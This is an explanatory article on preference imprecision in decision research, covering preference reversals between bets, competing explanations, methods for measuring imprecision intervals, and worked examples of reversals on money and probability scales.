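# Preference imprecision: stable values surrounded by a range of uncertainty

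## What does it mean to say that a preference is imprecise?

A preference is imprecise when a person cannot say exactly what something is worth to them, yet is sure that some prices are too high and others too low. Someone selling a bicycle may know that she would refuse £20 and accept £200, but be unsure about £90. Economists and psychologists who study imprecision treat this uncertainty as part of the person's preferences. The judgments she is sure of are stable, and the form of the question (a choice, a price, a rating) determines her answer only in the bounded range between them.

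Much of the interest in the idea comes from an experiment with bets. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the first bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Researchers call the first kind, with a high chance of a modest prize, a P-bet, and the second kind, with a low chance of a large prize, a $-bet. The students first picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each one.

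Many students picked the P-bet and then put a higher price on the $-bet. 127 of the 173 students did this for every pair in which they had picked the P-bet, while 144 never did the opposite. The money was imaginary, but the same pattern appeared among 14 students who played for real winnings, and later among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by using better incentives and tighter controls, but they replicated it.

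Choosing one option while putting a higher value on the other is a preference reversal. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) explains why this troubles economists. Suppose someone values the $-bet at $5 and the P-bet at $3. To her the $-bet is as good as $5, $5 is better than $3, and $3 is as good as the P-bet, so she should pick the $-bet. If she picks the P-bet, then (technical objections to the payment scheme aside) either her preferences are circular or they depend on whether she is asked to choose or to state a value. Standard theory rules out both by assuming transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and procedure invariance (equivalent ways of asking produce the same ranking).

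### The vocabulary

A lottery is a list of possible prizes with a probability for each, such as a 60% chance of £35 and a 40% chance of £17. Its certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount of money that a person regards as exactly as good as the lottery. If she regards a guaranteed £24 as exactly as good as playing, her certainty equivalent is £24. Its probability equivalent is the chance of winning some fixed prize that she regards as exactly as good as the lottery. If the fixed prize is £40 and she regards a 70% chance of winning it as exactly as good as the lottery, her probability equivalent is 70%.

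One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every respect and better in one. A sure £36 dominates the lottery just described, which never pays more than £35. Dominance limits sensible answers to an undominated range, here between £17 and £35.

Preferences are complete when, for every pair of options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Indifference means judging the two exactly equal, so any small improvement to one makes the person prefer it. Someone indifferent between the lottery and £24, for example, will prefer £24.50 to the lottery. Two options are incomparable when the person neither prefers one nor regards them as equal. A graduate has incomplete preferences if she is torn between law and music and stays just as torn after the law firm adds £100 to its offer.

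### Three readings of a reversal

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* opens with a joke that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used to sort views about value. Three baseball umpires explain how they judge pitches. The first calls them as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The second umpire represents the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. Preference reversals make that view hard to defend. The other two umpires represent two possible explanations for the reversals, and imprecision is a third.

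On the error reading, a person has one fixed value for each bet, much as she has a body temperature, and reports it with some inaccuracy. Responses do vary when people face the same bet repeatedly. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) describe a 1951 experiment in which Mosteller and Nogee offered people the same gambles on up to 14 occasions. One gamble had a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize that varied. One respondent never accepted when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. For prizes in between, his acceptance rate ranged from 7% to 93%. Economists still develop the error reading. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) includes a model of the reversal experiment in which each person has a certainty equivalent for each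 lottery and noise enters at that level.

Preference reversals run mostly in one direction, which is hard to explain as careless error because careless errors should produce a fair number in both directions. In the first of the 1971 experiments, by Braga's tabulation, 42.5% of all decisions combined choosing the P-bet with pricing the $-bet higher, and 3.1% combined choosing the $-bet with pricing the P-bet higher. Loomes and Pogrebna show with a worked example that noise alone can produce an imbalance if answers about the $-bet vary more widely than answers about the P-bet. Still, anyone who attributes reversals to error has to explain where the imbalance comes from.

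On the construction reading, the person had no value for the bet until somebody asked, and she then built one from whatever the question brought to mind. When asked for a price, she starts from the amount she could win and adjusts downward for the odds, usually too little. This inflates the price of the $-bet, because its prize is large and its odds call for a big adjustment. She has no such starting point when she is asked to choose between bets.

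Lichtenstein and Slovic used this idea to predict reversals before they found them, and their second experiment, with 66 students and 49 pairs of bets, gives it more detailed support. The more the $-bet's possible loss exceeded the P-bet's, the more students chose the P-bet (a correlation of .82), but this difference had no comparable effect on prices. The ratio of the two prizes correlated .55 with the number of students who priced the $-bet higher, but only −.03 with the number who chose the P-bet. If people were misreading a single stored value, the same features of a bet should have affected both answers.

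The imprecision reading lies between these two. Butler and Loomes, in *Imprecision as an Account of Violations of Independence and Betweenness*, take it from an unpublished 1986 paper by MacCrimmon and Smith. A person looking for the equivalent of a lottery can see which answers dominance rules out. She is confident that values close to those limits are too low or too high, but between them is an interval where she is less than sure. If pressed for a single figure, she gives one from that interval. In the terms of the joke, most pitches are plainly good or bad to her, and only those at the edge of the strike zone are nothing until she calls them. The $-bet leaves more room for high answers than the P-bet does, so an interval of this kind could tilt prices in the $-bet's favour. Butler and Loomes's *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon* examines a similar model,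 which predicts reversals in both directions, depending on how the experimenter asks for the value.

Some reversals may also occur because people's preferences really do run in a circle and people report them accurately. This appears to explain few reversals, since Slovic reports that only 10% were of this type in a 1990 experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman.

The three readings can all be true at once. A person might hold a rough value, construct an exact figure on the spot and then misreport it. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, found fewer reversals when people stated probability equivalents than when they stated certainty equivalents, and they needed both the form of the question and randomness in choice to explain the reversals.

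### One lottery, 37 rows

Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, designed a form on which people can report their range of uncertainty. For a lottery that pays £35 with a 60% chance and £17 otherwise, the form has 37 rows, listing guaranteed amounts from £17 to £35 in steps of 50p. For each amount, the respondent marks that she is sure she prefers the lottery, sure she prefers the money, or not sure.

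Cubitt and colleagues fill in the table for an imaginary respondent. She is sure she prefers the lottery to every amount up to £23, and the money from £27 upward. She is unsure in the seven rows from £23.50 to £26.50. Those rows are her imprecision interval, which is £3 wide. The experimenters also need a single switching point, because they may pay her according to any row, including one she was unsure about. She draws her line between £24 and £24.50, and they record a certainty equivalent of £24.

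A conventional experiment would have recorded only the £24 and lost the rest, which is also informative. The lottery pays £27.80 on average (0.6 × £35 + 0.4 × £17), and she is sure she would rather have £27 than play it. She is therefore averse to risk, and every value in her interval is consistent with that. How averse she is remains uncertain, because she gives up £1.30 of average payoff for safety at the top of the interval and £4.30 at the bottom. The interval also covers only £3 of the £18 range that dominance allows.

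The three readings differ on what the £24 is. On the error reading, it is a measurement of a value she already had, and the true figure might be £25. On the construction reading, she produced it in response to the table, and a different task could have led her to a quite different number. On the imprecision reading, it is one of several answers open to her, and £26 would not have been a mistake.

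### One word, several uses

Researchers have used "imprecision" to mean several things that need not occur together. Cubitt and colleagues note that some economists treat it as nearly a synonym for noise, or randomness in what people choose. Others mean incompleteness, the absence of any preference between two options. A third sense is vagueness, where the line between "sure" and "unsure" is itself blurred. Butler and Loomes allowed for degrees of doubt by letting respondents say that they "probably" preferred an option. Some work comes close to a fourth sense, thick indifference, in which a range of amounts all count as equal in value to the object. Cohen, Jaffray and Said did something similar in 1987 when they merged the sums over which people said they were indifferent with the sums over which they were uncertain. Thick indifference is awkward if taken literally, because a person who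 finds both £24 and £26 exactly as good as a lottery ought to find the two amounts equally good, and hardly anyone finds them so.

Here, a preference is imprecise if, over some bounded range of amounts, a person is not sure whether she prefers the amount or the object being valued. That range is her imprecision interval. The definition leaves the cause of her doubt open. She might expect to choose differently on different days, or find that her reasons on each side fail to settle the matter, and she may or may not have a true value that she cannot see. The definition also separates doubt from randomness. One person could be unsure about seven of the amounts offered and still switch from the object to the money at £24 every time, while another switches at a different amount each week without ever feeling unsure. In practice the two are related, since Cubitt and colleagues found that wider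 intervals went with less repeatable valuations.

### What the imprecision reading commits its holders to

A comparison belongs to the stable core of a person's preferences if she is sure of her answer and would give the same answer under any reasonable elicitation procedure. These two conditions need not coincide, since people can be sure of an answer today and sure of its opposite when someone rephrases the question. Those who hold the imprecision reading assume that the conditions mostly do coincide, and this assumption has consequences that experimenters can check.

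Outside the interval, different procedures should give the same result. The respondent with the £35/£17 lottery should prefer the lottery to £20 and £30 to the lottery, whether the experimenter asks for a choice, a selling price or a rating. Inside the interval, her answer may depend on the procedure. If she names £26 as a seller and £24 as a buyer, she has not contradicted any preference she was sure of. Since every answer should fall within the interval, her answers under any two procedures should differ by no more than its width, £3. The true width could be slightly larger because, with 50p steps, her doubt could begin just above £23 and end just below £27. Systematic violations would refute these predictions, but occasional slips would not.

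Asking each question many times and averaging the answers helps to separate the readings. If the error is unbiased, the averages from different procedures should converge on one number. On the imprecision reading, a gap may survive because a procedure can pull people towards the same end of the interval every time, but the gap cannot be wider than the interval. On the construction reading, a person's own sense of doubt does not limit the gap. Loomes and Pogrebna made this comparison with 184 people, who chose repeatedly between bets and sure sums and also priced each bet four times. The prices stayed well above the values implied by the choices, most of all for the $-bet, so unbiased error cannot fully explain the gap. A defender of fixed values can add a bias for each task, but with enough biases the error reading becomes hard to tell from the construction reading.

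The imprecision reading can be tested only if researchers measure the width of the interval separately from the disagreement it is meant to explain. If they infer the width from the size of the disagreement, no disagreement can ever be too large for the reading to explain. The interval also depends on the scale used to measure it. Cubitt and colleagues report that Butler and Loomes found different patterns of imprecision when people compared lotteries with money and when they compared them on a scale of probabilities, so an interval in pounds describes only a person's uncertainty about amounts of money.

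For a pair of bets, the limits follow from transitivity among the sure comparisons. Suppose someone's interval for the P-bet runs from £7 to £8 and her interval for the $-bet from £10 to £14. She is sure that the $-bet beats £9 and that £9 beats the P-bet, so she should be sure of choosing the $-bet and should not reverse. Reversals therefore require overlapping intervals. They should also be smaller when the person was sure of her choice. In the 1971 data, students rated how strongly they preferred each bet they picked, on a scale from 1 to 4. Those who picked the P-bet averaged 3.10 when they went on to reverse and 3.06 when they did not. This is evidence against the idea that people reverse because they were unsure which bet to choose. It is not decisive, because they may have been unsure about the prices, and a strong preference is not quite the same as a sure one.

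An interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed clearly shows what a breach looks like, though one student cannot show how common breaches are. He had three times chosen a P-bet with a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over a $-bet with an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600, and he had no doubts about his choice. His final prices were 400 for the P-bet and 550 for the $-bet. Asked whether he would revise the 550, he thought he might move it by "maybe 25 or 50". But a sure 400 points dominates the P-bet, which never wins more than that and sometimes loses 100. If he was sure that he preferred the P-bet to the $-bet, he should have been sure that he preferred 400 points to the $-bet too. Lichtenstein took him through a series of trades, based on his own answers, in which he lost 149 points a round, and he conceded the logic. To make his prices match his choice, he would have had to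 sell the $-bet for 399. He did not think that was its value, and he still said he would be happier playing the P-bet.

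## How is the width of the imprecise range measured?

Researchers mostly measure the imprecision interval by asking people where their doubt begins and ends. They disagree about how to ask and about what to do when people have no financial reason to answer honestly. The choice of procedure greatly affects how many people report imprecision. In one experiment, about 10% of participants reported any imprecision, while in another an average of 87% did so for each lottery.

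### Finding the edges of doubt

The response table goes back to the 1987 experiment by Cohen, Jaffray and Said, whose version had separate answers for being indifferent and being unsure. Because some participants misunderstood the difference, the researchers merged the two answers and used the midpoint of the merged interval as the certainty equivalent.

Cubitt and colleagues dropped the indifference column and let people pick their own certainty equivalent. A respondent first marks the rows she is sure about, then her switching point. She can see the whole table throughout, so she can go back and narrow the range she is unsure about if choosing a switching point has settled some of her doubts.

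Letting people choose their certainty equivalent from within the range was worthwhile, because they do not always pick the middle. For 11 of the 33 lotteries in this experiment, the average certainty equivalent differed significantly from the average midpoint. With a 99% chance of £22.50, the midpoints averaged £17.77 and the certainty equivalents £19.42. With a 5% chance of the same prize, the midpoints averaged £5.30 and the certainty equivalents £4.44. In both cases, the average certainty equivalent was closer to the likelier outcome than the average midpoint was.

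Other researchers have shown the amounts one at a time. In a study of how people value changes in the risk of non-fatal road injuries, Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1994) used a numbered disc behind a small window that showed a single sum. Each respondent said whether she was definitely willing to pay that sum, definitely not willing, or not sure. The interviewer turned the disc to a higher sum after a "willing" and to a lower one after a "not willing", until he found the highest sum she would definitely pay and the lowest she would definitely refuse. If the two differed, he asked for her best estimate.

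Butler and Loomes had tried a finer measure in 1988. People chose between a lottery and a sure sum, which rose if they took the lottery and fell if they took the money. With each choice they moved a cursor to one of 51 positions between "very confident" and "very unsure". The four lotteries all paid £6 on average, but people were unsure over a wider range of sums for a 20% chance of £30 than for an 80% chance of £7.50. No particular position on such a fine scale marks the edge of the interval, so the width depends on where the researcher puts the cut-off.

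In their later work, Butler and Loomes replaced the cursor with four answers: definitely A, probably A, probably B and definitely B. Suppose option A is a 60% chance of $60 and otherwise nothing. Option B starts as a 60% chance of $60 and otherwise $20, which dominates A, so nearly everyone answers "definitely B". The computer then makes B slightly worse, with a 58% chance of $60 and a 42% chance of $20, and the participant answers again. The chance of $60 keeps falling in steps of two percentage points until B is a sure $20. The computer then lowers the chance of $20, stopping when B is a 60% chance of $20 and otherwise nothing, which A dominates.

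During the sequence, the respondent moves from "definitely B" to "probably B", then to "probably A", and finally to "definitely A". The "probably" answers make up her imprecision interval, and the switch between the two kinds of "probably" is her point of equivalence. Half of the participants went through the sequence backwards, starting from the worst version of B. This method yields both an interval and a single figure from the same answers, but a respondent who leans neither way still has to choose "probably A" or "probably B".

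### No payment clearly rewards an honest "not sure"

Experimental economists are wary of answers that people have no incentive to get right. In the Nottingham experiment, Cubitt and colleagues used the standard remedy for certainty equivalents. They drew one table and one row at random for each participant and gave her whichever option she had said she preferred in that row, so misreporting a preference could only leave her with something she liked less. "Not sure" is harder to incentivize because it doesn't indicate which option to give her.

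A coin toss can decide the outcome when an unsure row comes up, and Cohen, Jaffray and Said settled such rows at random. But this turns the middle column into a third option, a gamble with equal chances of receiving the lottery and the money. Respondents might tick it because they enjoy leaving things to chance, or avoid it because they don't, regardless of how sure they are of their preference. Cubitt and colleagues rejected the coin toss for this reason. The coin toss also gives people a motive to hide mild doubts. A respondent who leans slightly towards the lottery gets it for certain by claiming to prefer it, but only half the time by admitting that she is unsure.

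Some researchers use the willingness to randomize rather than trying to eliminate it. *Measuring decision confidence*, by Qiu, Arts and Ong, for example, uses it in a paid measure of confidence. In Nottingham, the respondent's switching point also determined her choices in the rows she was unsure about, so her "not sure" marks didn't affect her payment. She had no reason to lie about them, but also no financial reason to choose them carefully.

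Bayrak and Kriström (2016), in *Is there a valuation gap?*, tried to attach consequences to both ends of the range. Their participants could state either a range of prices or a single price for two kinds of chocolate, a pack of soft drinks and a lottery ticket. In one version, called Buyer-Seller Uncertainty, participants answered before knowing whether they would buy or sell. The experimenters then drew a role, with equal chances, and a market price from 1 to 30 Swedish kronor. A buyer bought if the price fell inside or below her range, and a seller sold if it fell inside or above. A person whose true range is 5 to 10 kronor therefore risks paying too much if she raises the top to 12, and selling for too little if she lowers the bottom to 3.

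The rule discourages ranges that are too wide but does little to discourage ranges that are too narrow. Bayrak and Kriström's analysis assumes that a person is indifferent between the good and every price in her range. Someone whose range is 5 to 10 would then do equally well by stating 7.50. But if she has even a rough best guess, she loses money by stating her full range. Suppose she suspects that the good is worth about 7.50 to her. By stating 5 to 10, she agrees to buy at 8, 9 or 10 and to sell at 5, 6 or 7, and by her own estimate she loses on each trade. With 30 equally likely prices, her expected loss is 0.15 kronor, a small penalty for giving the answer the researchers want.

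The mechanism also misrepresents people who have exact values but want more for giving up a good than they would pay to get it. Someone who would buy at 5 kronor and sell at 10 cannot report both prices, because the rule does not allow a selling price above the buying price. Her best answer is 7.50, so she may have to sell the good for 8 when she wanted 10. The experimenters cannot tell her apart from someone who values the good at exactly 7.50, or from an unsure person who gave one price to be safe.

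Even so, the ranges were not arbitrary. For a ticket with a 50% chance of winning 30 kronor, people who did not know whether they would be buying or selling gave ranges that averaged 12.5 to 18.2 kronor. Among people who had to give a single price, buyers averaged 12.5 and sellers 20.2. Bayrak and Kriström take this as a sign that buyers quote the bottom of their range and sellers the top. The groups had only 13, 19 and 14 members, so the match only weakly supports that idea.

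### What unpaid reports can predict

Researchers can also check whether unpaid answers measure something real. Cubitt and colleagues considered the possibility that a participant with an exact preference might guess that the experimenters were looking for imprecision and mark a few rows on either side to please them. They tested whether the widths varied sensibly between lotteries, stayed the same when measured again, and predicted anything else.

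Of the 82 participants, three gave answers that the researchers could not interpret, which left 79. The 33 lotteries were divided between two kinds of session, so each person valued only about half of them. Fourteen lotteries came up a second time at the end of the session, after other tables and about 15 minutes of unrelated tasks.

On average, 87% of the people who saw a lottery reported an imprecision interval for it, and the share ranged from 61% to 100% across lotteries. The average width was a little over £4. Some people reported much wider intervals than others, but width was not related to gender or attitude to risk.

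The widths depended on the lottery in two ways, which five of the lotteries illustrate. The averages include people who reported no interval.

| Lottery | Gap between best and worst prize | Average width | Width as share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of £18, otherwise £14 | £4 | £1.00 | 25% |
| 40% chance of £30, otherwise £6 | £24 | £6.55 | 27% |
| 99% chance of £22.50, otherwise nothing | £22.50 | £2.80 | 12% |
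| 75% chance of £22.50, otherwise nothing | £22.50 | £5.40 | 24% |
| 5% chance of £22.50, otherwise nothing | £22.50 | £3.94 | 18% |

When the odds stayed the same, the width grew almost in proportion to the gap between the prizes. Raising both prizes by the same amount made little difference. When the prizes stayed the same, the range was narrower for lotteries closer to certainty. Its width was about 15% of the gap for lotteries nearly sure to pay one particular amount, and about 25% for those furthest from certainty.

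The steady share of the gap could be an artefact of the response table. The table always runs from the worst prize to the best, so people who marked off a quarter of any table would produce the same pattern. An experiment by Bateman and colleagues (2007), described by Butler and Loomes, gives some reason to worry about this. People ranked lotteries together with sure sums, and the implied values of two lotteries were about 50% higher when they were ranked among mostly less attractive lotteries than among more attractive ones. But the last three lotteries above had identical response tables, and the width for the 75% chance was still almost twice the width for the 99% chance, which a habit of marking off a fixed share cannot explain. The obliging participant does not explain everything either, since adding a margin on both sides of an exact value would normally leave that value in the middle,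 and people's certainty equivalents were often off-centre.

Repetition did not consistently widen or narrow the ranges. The average width rose for seven of the repeated lotteries and fell for the other seven, and only one change was statistically significant. Across all 14, the average change was about 0.5%.

The widths also predicted how much a person's certainty equivalent changed between the two measurements. Across the repeated lotteries, average width accounted for 82% of the differences in variability (R² = 0.82). This figure overstates the link, because widely separated prizes leave more room for both doubt and inconsistency. Cubitt and colleagues therefore also analysed individual answers, controlling for the lottery's features, and found that an extra £1 of width was associated with an extra 11p of change in the certainty equivalent. This relationship was statistically significant,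 but width and lottery features together explained only about 10% of the variation between individual answers.

The widths were much less useful for explaining violations of expected utility theory, which holds that people value a lottery by weighting the utility of each prize by its probability. If the theory is right, dividing the chances of winning in two lotteries by the same number should not change which one a person prefers. In Nottingham, 79% of people put a higher value on a sure £22.50 than on an 80% chance of £30. When both chances were divided by four, only 31% put a higher value on a 25% chance of £22.50 than on a 20% chance of £30.

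Butler and Loomes proposed that imprecision could account for these violations. If it does, people with wider intervals should be more likely to change their ranking. Cubitt and colleagues ran 24 simple tests of this, covering the pattern just described and a related one. Two were significant at the 5% level, and about one would be expected by chance. They also looked at a series of lotteries whose values, according to the theory, should only rise or only fall. Of 39 people, 35 broke this rule at least once, and in the one part of the series where imprecision made a difference, less precise people broke it less often. Each test involved about 40 people, so a weak link could have gone unnoticed, but imprecision in money values is still unlikely to be the main cause of these violations.

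### Cognitive uncertainty

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked participants for a percentage instead of an interval. If a participant said that a lottery was worth $13 to her, Enke and Graeber asked her on the next screen how certain she was that she actually valued it between $12.50 and $13.50. She answered from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. Her cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus her answer, so an answer of 70% means 30% uncertainty.

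Enke and Graeber's first version, from 2019, produced an interval. Participants used a slider to set two amounts between which they were certain the lottery's value lay. Each of the slider's 20 notches moved both amounts 25 cents further from the value they had already given. VoxEU's *Cognitive uncertainty* illustrates this with a person who values a 70% chance of $20 at $13 but thinks the right figure could be anywhere between $11 and $15. Enke and Graeber now prefer the percentage, which they consider more intuitive and easier to interpret quantitatively.

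However, a certainty percentage does not determine the width of the range. Suppose someone is 50% certain that her value lies within 50 cents of $13. If she considers every amount in some interval around $13 equally likely and rules out everything else, the interval is $2 wide. If her beliefs follow a bell curve, the range she is 95% sure of is about $2.90 wide. Asking how certain she is also presupposes that she has a value to be right or wrong about, an assumption the "not sure" column does not require.

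The results resemble those from Nottingham in some respects. People were uncertain about more than 80% of their lottery valuations, and uncertain people gave more variable answers when the same problem came up again. But Enke and Graeber also found that uncertain people responded less to the odds. They valued small chances of winning more, and large chances less, than people who were certain. When people reported no uncertainty, the typical valuation reflected the actual probabilities almost exactly.

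This is hard to reconcile with the weak link that Cubitt and colleagues found, because treating small chances as larger than they are is itself a departure from expected utility theory. Statistical power may explain part of the difference, since Enke and Graeber's two lottery experiments had 500 and 700 participants. The kind of violation also seems to matter. Bernheim, Lucia, Nielsen and Sprenger (2026) found that people with high cognitive uncertainty were less likely to change their ranking of two lotteries when the chances in both shrank by the same factor. Overall, the evidence links doubt to a weaker response to changes in the odds, but gives little reason to think that doubt explains every anomaly in choices between lotteries.

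Enke, Graeber and colleagues have since extended this work to more than 30 experiments from across economics. When people only choose between two options, they don't state a value that researchers could measure a range around. The researchers therefore ask how certain people are that their choice was the best decision given their preferences and the information they had. The answer measures how strongly a person doubts one comparison, but not how wide a range of values the doubt covers.

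Bernheim and his co-authors argue that many people misread this question. When asked why they had been uncertain, participants most often said that they could not know what they would receive. That sounds like uncertainty about how the lottery will turn out, which even a person with exact preferences would have. Enke and Graeber (2026) replied in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, which repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In 74% of the cases where not knowing what they would receive was the main reason, participants said that the risk had made it hard to know which decision was best, not merely that they were unsure what they would be paid.

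The reply only partly answers the criticism. The follow-up offered two answers, so careless participants would have split about evenly, and the true share who understood the question may be above 74%. But people gave these explanations after the fact, when they had been shown both readings. Taken at face value, the remaining 26% amount to about one in eight of all the decisions in which people had reported uncertainty. Enke and Graeber also point to a large set of choices between a lottery and a sure payment, each of which people faced five times. People contradicted themselves more often when the lottery's payoffs were more spread out, which suggests that risky outcomes do make choices harder.

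The response table might also measure uncertainty about the payoff rather than about preference, since its intervals widened as the prizes moved apart and narrowed near certainty, just as payoff uncertainty does. Two things count against this interpretation. The middle column of Cubitt and colleagues' table explicitly mentions being unsure about one's *preference*. And for lotteries with the same features, people with wider intervals changed their valuations more on the second occasion. Someone who ticked "not sure" only because she did not know whether she would win would have no reason to change her valuation more than others did.

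### Why one study found 10% and another 87%

The difference between the experiments is even larger than the gap between the two percentages. The 10% from Cohen, Jaffray and Said is a share of participants, while the 87% from Nottingham is an average over lotteries. The share of Nottingham participants who reported an interval for at least one lottery must be at least 87%.

The most plausible explanation is that the studies differed in what people gave up by reporting an interval. In the 1987 experiment, admitting doubt meant handing the decision to a random device. In Nottingham, people gave up nothing. Bayrak and Kriström's results fall in between. When participants knew their role, only one end of the range affected their trades, and between 50% and 83% gave a range, depending on the good and the role. When they did not know their role, both ends mattered, and between 46% and 62% gave a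 range. The goods and participants differed, and the groups were small, so the pattern is only suggestive. It fits the expectation that people with mild doubts will not report them if they lose something by doing so.

The layout probably also contributed. In 1987, participants who could not decide had an indifference column to tick, and they evidently confused indecision with indifference. In Nottingham, people first marked the rows they were sure about, and the remaining rows counted as doubtful. The steps between amounts also affect the count, because a person who is unsure only between £5.20 and £5.60 will show no interval on a table that goes up in whole pounds. Averaging the two figures would be a mistake, because the lower one is closer to the share of people whose doubt is strong enough that they will let chance decide, and the higher one is closer to the share who have any doubt they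 are willing to mention.

### Widths in money and widths in probability

Researchers can also measure the interval in probability equivalents. In *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*, Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010) show why a lottery with a wider interval than another in money can have a narrower one in probability. They consider a person whose answers vary because her attitude to risk changes from one moment to the next.

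Two of the lotteries in the experiment were a 25% chance of €84 and an 80% chance of €22, and the fixed prize was €120. A hypothetical participant has two moods. In a neutral mood, she judges lotteries by their average payoffs. In a cautious mood, she values each sum by its square root, so €84 is worth only about twice as much to her as €22, and she favours the safer lottery.

| | 25% chance of €84 | 80% chance of €22 |
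|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent, neutral mood | €21.00 | €17.60 |
| Certainty equivalent, cautious mood | €5.25 | €14.08 |
| **Spread in money** | **€15.75** | **€3.52** |
| Probability equivalent, neutral mood | 17.5% | 14.7% |
| Probability equivalent, cautious mood | 20.9% | 34.3% |
| **Spread in probability** | **3.4 points** | **19.6 points** |

Her answers are far more spread out for the 25% chance of €84 when measured in money, and for the 80% chance of €22 when measured in probability. This is because each lottery resembles one of the yardsticks. An 80% chance of €22 is not very different from a sure sum, so a change of mood hardly affects how the two compare. The same is true of a 25% chance of €84 and a small chance of €120, since both are long shots.

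The example concerns variation in answers, not doubt, although the Nottingham results suggest that the two go together. It also assumes that moods change how people feel about risk. If each lottery instead had one fixed value for her, which she perceived with some noise, the lottery with the noisier value should give more scattered answers on both scales. Loomes and colleagues asked for each equivalent six times and concluded that the usual models of noise around a fixed value do not suit such experiments.

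Dividing each width by the undominated range removes some of the disagreement between the scales. For the 25% chance of €84, sensible answers run from €0 to €84 in money and from 0% to 25% in probability. For the 80% chance of €22, they run up to €22 and 80%. The four spreads in the example are then between 14% and 24% of the undominated range. By Cubitt and colleagues' calculation, all the intervals in Butler and Loomes's two main studies, which used both scales, were between 21% and 28% of that range. Even after this adjustment, the riskier lottery in the example has the larger spread in money (19% against 16%) and the smaller one in probability (14% against 24%), so researchers who report which of two bets a person is less sure about need to specify the scale.

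## How can an imprecise range produce preference reversals?

MacCrimmon and Smith argued in 1986 that preference reversals can arise because a person who is unsure what a bet is worth rules out only the obviously wrong prices and picks from the rest. The $-bet's larger prize makes higher prices plausible than for the other bet, but not much lower ones, because, as Loomes and Pogrebna point out, the two bets usually have about the same worst outcome.

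In the 1971 pair described earlier, the P-bet could win $4 or lose $1, and the $-bet could win $16 or lose $2. Sensible prices for the $-bet can therefore be up to $12 higher than any sensible price for the P-bet, but at most $1 lower. The person doesn't name a price when she chooses between the bets, so this extra room for higher prices doesn't affect her choice. She may well pick the P-bet and then put a higher price on the $-bet.

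### One pair of bets on two scales

MacCrimmon and Smith also saw that the effect should flip if people state probability equivalents instead of prices. For example, a P-bet might offer an 80% chance of £12 and a $-bet a 25% chance of £50, with both paying nothing otherwise. The fixed prize for the probability equivalents is £60.

| | P-bet: 80% chance of £12 | $-bet: 25% chance of £50 |
|---|---|---|
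| Undominated prices | £0 to £12 | £0 to £50 |
| Price equal to the average payoff | £9.60 | £12.50 |
| Room above that price | £2.40 | £37.50 |
| Undominated chances of £60 | 0% to 80% | 0% to 25% |
| Chance of £60 with the same average payoff | 16% | 20.8% |
| Room above that chance | 64 points | 4.2 points |

Suppose someone's imprecision interval is £7 to £10 for the P-bet and £6 to £18 for the $-bet. She is equally likely to name any price in each interval, and since she is unsure which bet she prefers, she picks each half the time. Her price for the P-bet averages £8.50, and 79% of the $-bet's interval lies above that, so she prices the $-bet higher 79% of the time. In about 40% of cases she picks the P-bet but prices the $-bet higher, which is the standard reversal. In about 10% she picks the $-bet but prices the P-bet higher.

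This imbalance arises because the $-bet's interval extends further upward than downward. An equally wide interval centred on £8.50, from £2.50 to £14.50, would make the two kinds of reversal equally common.

Now suppose she states what chance of winning £60 would be as good as each bet. An 80% chance of £60 is clearly better than the P-bet, and a 25% chance is clearly better than the $-bet, so her answers for the P-bet can go higher. If her intervals are 12% to 40% for the P-bet and 15% to 23% for the $-bet, she gives the P-bet the higher figure 75% of the time. Opposite reversals then make up 37.5% of cases and standard ones 12.5%.

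These intervals are invented, and the argument does not determine where an interval lies within the undominated range or which part of it a person will answer from. If the person in the example always named the bottom of her interval, she would price the P-bet at £7 and the $-bet at £6, so she would never make a standard reversal. If Bayrak and Kriström are right that buyers quote the bottom of their range and sellers the top, standard reversals should be less common among buyers.

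The example also allows what economists call a strong reversal, in which someone chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet above the most that the P-bet could pay. The $-bet's interval extends to £18, so half of her prices for it exceed £12. She might price the $-bet at £15 and then choose the P-bet, which can never pay more than £12. This would not contradict anything she was sure of, because she was unsure both whether the $-bet was worth £15 and whether she preferred it to the P-bet. Imprecision cannot excuse the student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview, because he had no doubts about his choice.

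### The 2007 experiment

Butler and Loomes tested both predictions in 2007 with 89 students and staff at the University of Western Australia. The P-bet was a 70% chance of A$24, and the $-bet was a 25% chance of A$80. Participants compared each bet with a series of sure sums and with a series of chances of winning A$160, using the four answers from "definitely" to "probably" described earlier. The points where their preferences switched gave their certainty and probability equivalents. They also chose directly between the two bets. The experimenters paid each participant according to one of their direct choices, and average earnings were A$26.

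Collins and James give the results as shares of all comparisons.

| Scale used to value the bets | Chose the P-bet, valued the $-bet higher | Chose the $-bet, valued the P-bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Sure sums of money | 50.2% | 0.7% |
| Chances of winning A$160 | 5.2% | 18.0% |

Standard reversals heavily outnumbered opposite ones on the money scale, by 134 to 2, while opposite reversals outnumbered standard ones on the probability scale, by 48 to 14. These counts are calculated from the shares, assuming 267 comparisons on each scale, or three for each participant.

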